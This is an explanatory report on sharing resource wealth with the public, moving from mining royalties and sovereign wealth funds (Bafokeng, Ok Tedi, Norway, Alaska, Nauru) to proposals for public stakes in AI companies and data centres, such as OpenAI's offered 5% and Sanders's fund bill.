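A minority investor in a data centre could lose its place in the same way. Large projects change while they wait for grid connections, customers and court rulings, and each change can require investors to put in more money or take on more risk. Usually only the company with the larger balance sheet can stay in.

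### The Bafokeng swap royalties for shares

The Royal Bafokeng Nation, a community of about 150,000 people near Rustenburg in South Africa, owns land above some of the world's richest platinum deposits. Its members bought much of this land in the nineteenth century, partly with wages from the diamond mines at Kimberley. After years of litigation, the mining company Impala Platinum agreed in 1999 to pay the Nation 22% of the taxable income it earned from the Nation's land.

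In 2007 the Nation exchanged its future royalties for shares. Impala paid the Nation about 10.6 billion rand in advance, and the Nation used the money to buy about 75 million new Impala shares at roughly 140 rand each, after adjusting for a later share split. Including the shares it already had, the Nation owned about 13% of Impala and was its largest shareholder. Impala's shares passed 300 rand in 2008, but the platinum price crashed that year.

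The Nation's investment company then sold about half its Impala shares over 18 months to spread its risk, according to Engineering News' *Bafokeng slashes Implats holding*. By the end of the sale, in 2016, the shares were worth far less than the Nation had paid, although it had collected several years of dividends. It might not have done better with the royalty, because that depended on profit and would have fallen too. Unlike the royalty, though, the shares could be sold, and in 2008 they would have fetched more than double their cost.

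The Nation's other mining company did better. Royal Bafokeng Platinum listed in November 2010 at 60.50 rand a share, according to Fasken's *Royal Bafokeng Platinum raises R2.98 billion IPO* (2010). Eleven years later, two larger miners wanted to buy it. Impala dropped its bid when the Nation withdrew its support, and the Nation sold about a third of the company to Northam Platinum instead (S&P Global, 2021). Northam paid 180.50 rand a share, about three times the listing price. Impala eventually acquired the company by buying out the remaining shareholders (Impala Platinum, 2023).

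By 2016 the Nation's investments were worth 41.2 billion rand before debts, or about $18,000 per member. It has spent part of its income on schools, roads and clinics, but unemployment in its villages has stayed high. Some families also argue that their ancestors bought particular farms for themselves, so the land and the platinum money never belonged to the Nation as a whole.

### Ok Tedi and the cancelled shares

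The Ok Tedi copper and gold mine, in the remote Western Province of Papua New Guinea, poured up to 90 million tonnes of waste a year into a river system, flooding gardens and killing forests downstream. In 1999 its main owner, the Australian company BHP, told the government that it wanted to close the mine. The government wanted to keep it open because the mine accounted for 30% of the economy.

In 2001 BHP agreed to give up its 52% stake in return for protection from lawsuits over the damage. It didn't trust the government with the shares, so the two sides created an independent company in Singapore, the PNG Sustainable Development Program. The company had to invest two-thirds of its dividends until the mine closed and could spend the remaining third. Only a third of that spending was reserved for Western Province, so about 11 cents of each dollar of dividends would reach the affected province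 while the mine was running.

A separate company already held 10% of the mine's shares on behalf of landowners. But the new company in Singapore had no shareholders. BHP and various national institutions appointed its board, and the people along the river chose none of the original directors. The mine did need the communities' agreement to keep operating.

The copper boom made the trust rich. The trust's stake in the mine rose to 63% when the mine bought out another investor. *PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (Wylie 2025) reports that by the end of 2012 the trust had received $1.8 billion in dividends, spent almost $475 million on 662 projects and saved $1.35 billion. Its projects were less impressive. It spent $40 million preparing for a port it had not built and $45 million studying a huge hydroelectric dam, and one review concluded that it had probably wasted a lot of money by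 spending before it had the staff and procedures it needed.

Peter O'Neill, who became prime minister in 2011, argued that BHP still had too much influence and that a fund in Singapore reflected a colonial attitude. In September 2013 parliament cancelled the trust's shares, issued new ones to the state and let the prime minister decide whether to pay any compensation. The legislation passed on the day it was introduced, with no votes against, according to Stephen Howes's *The remarkable story of the nationalization of PNG's largest mine* (Devpolicy Blog, 2013). Howes, an economist who had earlier helped to review the trust's work, thought its independence had led to its downfall, because it had no foreign government and few corporate friends to defend it.

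The trust shelved $136 million of projects and dismissed 84 of its 91 employees. International arbitrators decided they had no jurisdiction over the shares, and courts in Papua New Guinea rejected the trust's claims. But its savings were in Singapore, where a court ruled in 2019 that the government had no right to control them. The government lost its appeal in 2020.

The trust has received no money from the mine since then, but its investments returned almost 12% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Kroll's *Independent Review* (2026). In 2025 they earned $263 million, more than four times the trust's expenses. Kroll checked documents and interviewed staff but did not visit any projects, so its review is better evidence about the trust than about life in Western Province.

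Mongolia lost years of dividends at Oyu Tolgoi because of debt. The Ok Tedi trust's shares paid very well until Papua New Guinea's government cancelled them. In both countries the community or state relied mostly on one mine, and only the Ok Tedi trust had moved much of its money elsewhere before the dispute.

### How a data centre differs from a mine

A mining company has to go where the ore is, which gives the landowner or the state a claim on the extra profit from a rich deposit. A data centre extracts nothing from the ground, and its owner could usually have built it somewhere else, so a town can demand at most what it would cost the developer to go elsewhere.

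Suppose the 300-megawatt campus would cost 2% more to build at the next-best site. The difference is $84 million, or about $8 million a year over 15 years at 5% interest, which is $810 a year for each of the town's 10,000 residents. If the town asks for more, the developer would do better to build at the other site. If two towns have equally good sites, the developer can make them compete until neither gets much more than its own costs.

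Access to electricity can make a site much harder to replace. If the next-best site had to wait an extra year for a grid connection, the owners would have to wait for $500 million of rent and the tenant for its computers. A town with spare grid capacity is therefore in something like Shetland's position, because it controls a convenient place to use a valuable resource that it doesn't own. But Shetland's experience in 1995 is a warning, because the companies needed only a plausible alternative to win their concessions.

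Governments can charge royalties on oil because they usually own it, but they don't own computing in the same way. A royalty on a data centre would therefore need either a contract or a new tax, and many American towns cannot impose a new tax without their state's permission. States can also divide the money as they like. West Virginia's formula already spreads data centre tax well beyond the host county, as Colombia's reform did with royalties.

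Oil and mining income eventually stops because the resource runs out, which is the usual argument for saving part of it, as Alaska and Norway do. A data centre's tax base can shrink faster than a mine's. On the example campus, the $105 million from a 1% tax on new chips would fall to $17.5 million by the sixth year if the chips lost a sixth of their original value each year and the tenant did not replace them. A county that hired staff based on the first payment would have trouble paying them long before the data centre closed.

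Governments have often won better terms from mining companies after construction, when the company can no longer take its investment away. Botswana did this with De Beers. A town is less likely to manage this with a data centre, because the tenant can put its next set of chips in another state and the town may already have signed a long tax abatement. The town's best chance to renegotiate may come when the developer wants to expand and needs more land, power or permits, as Meta did in Louisiana when its plans grew from 2 gigawatts to 5.

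## What have sovereign wealth funds done for the people who own them?

Sovereign wealth funds have provided lasting income where governments saved money from a resource, invested it in other assets and limited withdrawals. Norway's fund is worth about $2.3 trillion, or $410,000 per resident, and helps pay for public services. Alaska's is worth $91.9 billion and has sent residents a payment every year since 1982, though they now get about a third of the amount set by the legal formula. Alberta saved little for decades, and Nauru lost almost all of its savings. Equal cash payments do not seem to have reduced employment in Alaska, and payments from a casino helped children in poor Cherokee families.

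### How a fund makes temporary income last

A fund of this kind begins with income that will run out, such as oil royalties. The government puts some or all of it into the fund, whose managers buy shares, bonds and property. A rule limits how much the government can take out each year, and any earnings above that limit stay invested and produce further earnings.

The sustainable payout is the sum the fund can pay each year while keeping its value per resident the same after inflation:

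*A* = *W* × (*e* − *p* − *g*)

Here *A* is the yearly payout, *W* the value of the fund, *e* its yearly return after costs, *p* inflation and *g* population growth.

The town of 10,000 people with a free 5% share of the 300-megawatt campus could set up a small fund like this. The town receives about $4.8 million a year. This example assumes that those payments keep pace with inflation, the fund returns 7% a year and prices rise by 3%. If the town saves every payment during the 15-year lease, the fund will hold about $96 million in today's money when the lease ends. With a stable population, it could then pay out 4% a year, which is $3.8 million or about $380 per resident. That is less than the $480 a year each resident could have received during the lease, but it would continue even if the tenant left. If the town's population grew by 1% a year, the fund could pay only about $290 per resident.

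Residents would go 15 years without any payment, which few councils would find easy to defend at an election. A town could compromise by saving half the income.

Returns vary from year to year, so many funds base their payouts on an average. Alaska's limit is 5% of the fund's average value over five years. The latest average was $79.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), which allows a payout of $4.0 billion in the year that began in July 2026. To sustain payouts at this rate, the managers must earn 5% a year more than inflation. They earned 9.02% a year over the ten years to December 2025, above the 8.20% they needed. They had been falling short a few years earlier, when the Juneau Empire reported that withdrawals had exceeded earnings in four of the previous five years.

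### Norway, Alberta and Nauru

| Fund | Value in 2026 | Per resident | Limit on withdrawals | What residents get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $2.3 trillion | $410,000 | About 3% a year, by political agreement | Public services and lower taxes |
| Alaska | $91.9 billion | $124,000 | Constitution protects the principal; ordinary law limits the draw to 5% | Public services and a yearly payment |
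| Alberta | C$36 billion (forecast) | C$7,000 | None for decades; the government now promises to keep all income | Mostly past spending and low taxes |
| Nauru's phosphate trust | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | None that held | Past spending |

Norway's parliament set up its fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. All the state's net income from oil and gas goes in, including profits from its own shares in the fields. The managers invest it outside Norway, mostly in small stakes in thousands of companies, and vote at those companies' shareholder meetings. Under a guideline from 2001, the government may spend the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It originally estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The money goes into the ordinary budget, with no direct payments to citizens.

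Norway's sovereign wealth fund returned 4.3% a year between 1998 and 2025, after inflation and costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. On 30 September 2026 it held 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). If the government spent 3% of the fund a year, which is less than the fund's past return, it could spend about 660 billion kroner, or $12,000 per resident.

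The fund had lost 670 billion kroner in the previous three months, about as much as the government may spend in a year. About 72% of its investments were in shares in the middle of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*, and the managers warn that its value could fall a long way. The spending rule is only a guideline, so parliament could drop it at any time. Governments spent more than 3% of the fund during the pandemic but came back below that afterwards, and most parties have accepted the rule for 25 years.

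Alberta started its Heritage Fund in 1976, the same year Alaska started its own, and put in 30% of its oil and gas revenue. It halved that share in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987. For most of the next three decades, the province spent the fund's investment income. The fund held about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and about C$16 billion in 2020, while prices roughly doubled, so it lost more than a third of its buying power. Albertans benefited at the time through low taxes and better-funded services. They also got one cheque for C$400 each in 2006, paid from a budget surplus.

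The province has since changed course. The Government of Alberta's *Q2 update* (2026) forecasts that the fund will pass C$36 billion this fiscal year, more than double its value in 2020, and repeats a goal of C$250 billion by 2050. To reach that goal, the fund would have to grow about 8.4% a year, including new deposits. In its October announcement, *Alberta delivers another budget surplus!* (2026), the government promised to keep all the fund's income invested. That promise is easy to keep for now, because high oil prices have led the province to expect a surplus of C$8.5 billion. Alberta stopped saving in the 1980s when oil prices fell, and a later government could do the same.

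Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, gained control of its phosphate mines around its independence in 1968. It put part of the income into a trust meant to support its people once the phosphate ran out. By about 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion, or over A$100,000 for each of the island's roughly 9,000 residents. The trust's managers bought hotels and office buildings abroad, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne.

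The government then borrowed against these properties to cover its deficits and the losses of the national airline. It also took bad advice, some of it dishonest, and published few accounts. Phosphate income shrank in the 1990s, the debts grew, and in 2004 creditors took control of the remaining properties. Nauru had moved much of its money out of phosphate, so a lack of diversification does not explain the loss. The government could spend and borrow almost without limit, and citizens could not see how much money was gone. In 2015 Nauru started a new fund. Foreign governments contribute to it, and Nauru cannot withdraw money until the 2030s.

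### Alaska's fight over the yearly draw

Alaskan voters created the Permanent Fund after state legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million, as Jones and Marinescu (2022) recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*. The 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund's principal, which nobody can spend without amending the constitution again. The earnings go into a separate account, which legislators can spend by an ordinary vote.

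Alaska's yearly Permanent Fund dividend began in 1982. Legislators had wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this broke the guarantee of equal treatment, so everyone who has lived in the state for a full year, including children, gets the same amount. The formula in state law adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of it, and divides half of the result among eligible residents.

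The state followed that formula until 2016, when low oil prices had left it with a large budget deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion set aside for dividends, and each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the state to pay dividends automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. It found that the constitution protects the money going into the fund, but that spending the fund's earnings is subject to the yearly budget process, including the governor's veto. The formula is still in the law, but legislators can ignore it, and News From The States reports that they have typically cut the dividend to balance the budget.

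Under a 2018 law, the state uses its 5% annual draw to pay for both dividends and public services. The fund now provides about two-thirds of the revenue the state can spend freely, more than oil does. Every extra dollar for dividends leaves a dollar less for schools, roads or police unless the state finds the money elsewhere.

In 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for $2.37 billion for dividends, which would have used 59% of the draw and paid about $3,800 per person (Alaska Legislative Finance Division, *Transaction Change Detail*, 2026). A version of the House budget kept that payment by taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account, which is separate from the Permanent Fund. Three Republicans joined the majority to remove the payment (KMXT, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford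 it. The House settled on $1,500 and the Senate cut that to $1,000, which cost $674 million, or 17% of the draw. Residents also got $200 towards energy costs.

The campaigner Brad Keithley argues in *The Friday column* (2026) that cutting dividends amounts to a tax, and that it takes more from 80% of Alaskan families than the alternatives would. By his figures, the dividend formula would have paid about $3,900 per person, so a family of four lost about $10,800, which is 36% of an income of $30,000 but only 3.6% of an income of $300,000. The economist Matthew Berman, whom Keithley cites, called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax, so legislators have other ways to raise the money. They argue that residents also use the services the money pays for, and poor families may depend on them most.

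### Do personal payments protect a fund?

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that Alaskans who received a yearly cheque would stop politicians from raiding the fund. For more than 30 years, the evidence suggested that he was right. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, 83% said no.

Voters have been much less successful since 2016. Walker became unpopular after the veto and abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. Dunleavy won after promising full dividends, but legislators refused to pay them. Adjusted for inflation, the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the lowest since the programme began (Sorrell 2025, *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD*).

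Dividends also create pressure to spend more. In 2022 legislators considered paying each resident $5,500 but settled on about $3,200 after a vote to spend from savings failed, as Brooks reports in *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK'd with $3,200 payout*. The larger dividend in the 2026 House budget would also have required spending savings. A voter who expects a cheque this October has more reason to support such plans than to care about the fund's value in 2060.

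Breaches of the savings rules attract much less attention. The constitution stops legislators from spending the principal, but inflation reduces its value, so they are supposed to move some of the earnings into it each year to compensate. In the year to June 2026, they moved nothing, although the transfer should have been about $1.5 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). They have made no transfer in seven of the past twelve years, by the count in Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). A large extra transfer in 2020 made up for some of the missed ones, and legislators have budgeted the full amount for the current year.

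Skipping a transfer keeps the money in the fund, but in the account that legislators can spend. That account held $10.6 billion of realised earnings in June 2026, on top of the next draw. Few Alaskans would notice a skipped transfer, while a smaller cheque is obvious to everyone. Deven Mitchell, the chief executive of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, has written that the vast majority of Alaskans understand very little about how the fund works, including which part of it is protected.

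Alaska's constitution has protected the state's savings more than the dividend has, because it bars legislators from spending the principal. Norway built a much larger fund without paying its citizens a dividend. Nauru's landowners received cash from phosphate, but their trust still failed. Hammond's idea may still have worked for a time, since the dividend probably kept legislators from spending the earnings on other things while oil money was plentiful. But Alaska is one case, and nobody knows what its legislators would have done without a dividend.

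The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts and put the 5% limit into the constitution. In October 2025 the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation said its four public trustees and its outside advisers unanimously called this the fund's most urgent issue. If Alaskans agreed, legislators could no longer drain the earnings account, but they would still argue every year over how to divide the draw.

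### What equal payments do for households

Alaska's dividend does not seem to have reduced the share of people with jobs, although the usual objection to paying everyone is that they will work less. Almost everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so there is no unpaid group there to compare them with. Jones and Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had closely resembled it before 1982. The share of Alaskans with a job was about 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison. The share in part-time work was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%.

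Studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend should have cut employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local businesses made up the difference by hiring more people as residents spent their dividends there. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the country, which fits that explanation. The study cannot show whether the extra part-timers had cut their hours or had not been working before. Alaska's economy is also unusual, and a comparison built from other states may miss the effect of its oil booms and slumps. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced hours of work.

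Alaska's dividend has clearly reduced poverty, though by an uncertain amount. Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. Berman later found that it cut the poverty rate among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to 22%. Both studies subtract the dividend from each family's income and count how many more people would be poor. They have no comparison group and assume that people would have earned the same without the payment. If some would have worked more, the true effect is smaller.

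Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer compared police reports in Anchorage before and after Alaska paid its annual dividend. Incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 14% the day after the payment and by 10% over the next four weeks, while property crime fell by 8%. Smaller monthly payments might avoid some of the increase in drug and alcohol incidents.

The best evidence on children comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. The tribe opened a casino in 1997 and shared half of the profits equally among its members, about $4,000 a year for each adult. Researchers had been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American. A 2010 study by Randall Akee and colleagues used these records to compare Cherokee children with non-Native children in the same area, and children who were young when the payments began with those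 who were nearly grown up.

In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also cut by 22% the chance that a child had committed a minor crime by age 16 or 17. Parents did not work less, and they seemed to get on better with their children. In later work, Akee and colleagues found that the children also had fewer emotional and behavioural problems.

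The comparison with non-Native neighbours helps to separate the effect of the payments from the casino's general effect on the area. It does not separate out the effects of the tribal services that the other half of the profits paid for, or of the casino's preference for hiring tribal members. The tribe also held each child's own payments in trust until 18 for those who had finished high school and until 21 for the rest, so some teenagers may have stayed in school only to get the money sooner. The sample of Cherokee children was small and came from one tribe.

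If the cash did cause these benefits, a tax-funded payment of the same size would probably have done as much without any ownership. The payments were also larger than a host town is likely to provide. The average Alaskan family received about $3,900 a year in Jones and Marinescu's study, while a free 5% share of the example campus would pay a family of four about $1,900.

### Why a fund should not hold only AI assets

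When oil prices fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016, Alaska's budget collapsed but its fund did not. The fund's managers had invested the oil money in a portfolio that by then had little to do with oil. According to Jones and Marinescu, a year's oil revenue equalled 12.2% of the fund in 1982 but only 0.6% in 2016. In the year to June 2026, royalties added $535 million to the fund, while its investments earned $8.2 billion. The fund aims to hold about a third of its money in listed shares and the rest in bonds, property, private companies and other assets.

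A fund that held only data centres and AI companies would depend on the same industry that pays into it. If demand for AI fell, the shares it held would lose value and their dividends would shrink, just when a host town was losing tax revenue and jobs.

Such a fund would also struggle to pay a steady sum, because AI companies pay out little cash. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, calls these companies "high-growth and cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects". If the fund had to sell shares to pay out 4% of its original value each year, and the share price fell by half, it would have to sell 8% of its remaining shares in the first year and a larger percentage each year after that unless the price recovered.

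One good argument for holding AI shares anyway is that they would insure people whose jobs AI might replace, because the shares would do best in the same circumstances in which those people lost wages. That may justify a large holding in a national fund, which several politicians have proposed. But the shares would do little to insure a host town, whose main risk is that AI does badly and its data centre closes.

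Alaska and Norway received cash from oil and could invest it anywhere from the start. A fund that received shares in AI projects would have to sell some of them to spread its risk, as the Bafokeng did with their platinum shares, and it would lose votes with each sale. It might also have to sell while prices were still rising. Alaska's fund earned 6.63% in the second half of 2025, against 7.30% for a simple index portfolio, and its chief investment officer, Marcus Frampton, attributed its weaker short-term results to its smaller holding of expensive software and technology shares. The trustees of an AI fund would face much more pressure to delay selling, because any shares they sold would probably keep gaining value while the boom lasted.

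## Should the public own shares in the AI companies instead?

National ownership would give everyone in the country a claim on the AI developers, but the stake would have to be very large to pay each person much. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government 5% of the company, which is worth about $125 per American, or $5 a year at a 4% annual payout. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company, and his office thinks this could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. That would require the companies to pay out far more cash than they do now.

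### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings. It leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the fund's first money would come from. Futurism objected that this would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, and that the government could expand unemployment insurance instead.

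In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the stake's value on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman had discussed the plan, modeled on Alaska's oil fund, with President Trump, two cabinet members and Sanders, according to Euronews (2026). Sanders thought the stake was far too small.

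OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could hand over similar stakes. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no indication that any of them had agreed.

Trump has been interested but vague. ProPakistani's *US Govt Could Own Part of OpenAI Soon* (2026) reports that in June he spoke of giving "pieces" of companies to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Vice President JD Vance indicated the same month that the White House would support owning stock in AI companies. In July Trump acknowledged the talks with OpenAI but did not confirm a deal. The data centre "dividend" he called for in October involved no shares. He had suggested a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena found little progress on it by July 2026.

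OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 research projects, worth $1 million in total plus computing credits. One of them compares social wealth funds with employee and pension ownership, and its results are due in 2027.

At least one foreign state already has a financial interest in OpenAI. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, bought its shares when it co-led the March funding round.

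### Sanders's half

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would require each large AI company to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the fund. Someone who owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would have to do this for each class of share, including those with extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

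The levy covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. Google and Amazon would have to do this even though they now use AI in almost every part of their business.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The commission would vote the fund's shares, publish how it voted every quarter and choose as many directors as its votes allowed.

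Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the companies' financial solvency, even when this cost the other owners money. The fund would usually win shareholder votes with half the voting rights, one vote short of a majority, because some shareholders in a listed company never vote.

The bill has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The idea is more popular with the public, and in a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans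 agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to such a fund.

### Anthropic's crisis measures and Britain's bond

The findings at the start of Sanders's bill overstate Anthropic's position by naming it among the companies that have proposed a fund of this kind. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes nine groups of policies, mostly suggested by outside economists, and says that they are not necessarily the company's own views. It lists national sovereign wealth funds with AI shares among the ideas for a fast-moving scenario with dramatic job losses.

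In June 2026 Anthropic published its own recommendations in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arranged by how bad unemployment gets. At around 5% unemployment, it would let more people have government-backed investment accounts and would allow those accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment, alongside a basic income, and says it is less certain what would work then. In October it pledged 5% of its own stock to a fund for the "public good", without waiting for any of these conditions to be met.

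In Britain, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy have proposed an "AI Bond" in a paper for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. As Anthropic describes it, the bond would fund investment in the technology AI depends on and spread the returns across the country, because AI research jobs are likely to cluster in a few cities such as London.

The British government has chosen a more conventional approach. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched a Sovereign AI Fund with £500 million to invest in British companies, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. Its first three investments include Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet. The fund is meant to support innovation and national security. Shared equally among the population, it would come to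 about £7 per person.

### What Washington got from Intel

The US government had already become a large shareholder in a technology company. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already promised Intel, mostly under the 2022 CHIPS Act. Intel's other shareholders bore the cost, because each now owned a smaller part of the company.

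The U.S. government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel when the market price was $24.80. By the end of 2025 the price was about $37, which made the stake worth $16 billion, or $47 per American. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, so the government gets no cash from the stake unless it sells.

The government's stake in Intel gave it almost no control. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. At US Steel in 2025, the government instead took a single "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but gives it no claim on the profits.

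By Schena's count, the administration had made about 30 such investments by July 2026, worth $27 billion in total. The income goes to the government and is not set aside for any specific use, so a stake in OpenAI on the same terms would not by itself pay individuals a dividend.

### What each person would receive

The largest cash offer described earlier to a data centre's neighbours is the developer NorthPoint's $10,000 for each household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. The table compares it with the national proposals, assuming a US population of 342 million and 2.5 people per household.

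| Claim | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| US government's Intel shares, end of 2025 | $47 | None |
| 5% of OpenAI | $125 | $5, at a 4% payout |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $2,050 | $82, at a 4% payout |
| NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township | $4,000 | $160, if invested at 4% |
| Sanders's fund | $20,500 | $1,020, at the bill's 5% payout |

NorthPoint's offer is worth about 32 times as much to a household as its share of OpenAI's 5% would be. Sanders's fund would be worth five times as much as NorthPoint's offer, and it would go to every household in the country.

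The last row relies on an estimate from his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, the whole is worth $14 trillion, or 16 times OpenAI's March valuation. Most of that value must therefore lie in chipmakers and the AI businesses of the big technology companies. The estimate also uses current share prices, which would probably fall if investors learned that the government was taking half the votes.

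Finding the cash is harder. A 5% payout would take $350 billion a year from the fund. Under the bill, no payment can force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Because the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends in total, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. Meta paid only about 5% of its profit in dividends in the first quarter of 2026. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, each American would get about $100 a year.

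The commission could use its votes to demand larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips and research. It could also sell some shares, though it would lose its half of the votes. Otherwise Congress would have to borrow to make up the difference. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right object to a sovereign wealth fund because a government in deficit would have to go further into debt to pay for it. A levy in shares would avoid borrowing to buy the stake, but the government might still have to borrow to pay the dividend.

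Sanders's office argues that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not lose any money it had invested, because it would have paid nothing for its shares. But a fall in share prices would quickly reduce the yearly payments, because Sanders's bill uses a one-year average, while Alaska bases its withdrawals on a five-year average. If share prices halved and stayed low, the $1,020 payment would drop to about $510 by the following year.

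### Objections to a levy in shares

Critics worry that a government with shares in AI companies could not regulate them impartially, and they also object to the levy. The libertarian Cato Institute points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned, as Gioino reports in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (2026). Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people created.

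Training AI models on people's work is a good reason to pay somebody, but a weaker reason to pay the US Treasury. Oil under Alaska belongs to the state, whereas a novel belongs to its author, who may not be American. Training is also no reason for a chipmaker or a data centre's landlord to hand over half its shares, since neither trained a model on anybody's work.

The levy may also be unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 2015 the Supreme Court applied this to a federal programme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. Courts don't ordinarily count taxes as takings, and the bill calls the levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". That label also helps the levy avoid the constitutional rule that a direct tax on property must be divided among the states by population. But a company would have to surrender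 half its shares however much or little AI work it does, so a court might conclude that the levy falls on its property rather than on its AI activity.

The standard economic defence of a surprise levy on existing wealth is that it doesn't discourage the investment that created the wealth, because that investment has already happened. But this holds only if investors believe the levy won't be repeated, and Sanders's "one-time" tax would continue. Whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

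Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the first levy, and the fund owns half. It then sells $100 billion of new shares to build data centres:

| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fund | $500 billion | $550 billion |
| Existing private owners | $500 billion | $450 billion |
| New investors | None | $100 billion |

The existing private owners lose $50 billion, equal to half the money raised. Companies could avoid this by borrowing instead, and many AI companies already have heavy debts. Start-ups would face a similar problem as they approached $200 million in revenue, because one more sale could cost their owners half the company. Earlier investors would allow for that and pay less. A levy only on existing companies would avoid most of these effects, but the fund's share would shrink as the companies issued more stock.

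Critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill would keep taxing a company that moved if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if it was still managed mainly from the United States and had a quarter of its staff, assets or income there. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to avoid the tax by moving its legal home abroad, but they would not stop investors from investing in a new company in another country.

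The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that Sanders's fund could weaken competition. The fund would appoint directors at all the leading AI companies and give them the same goals. US law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two rival companies, because the companies might then stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts anyone could enforce this. Large fund managers such as BlackRock already hold shares in many rivals, though none holds half of each.

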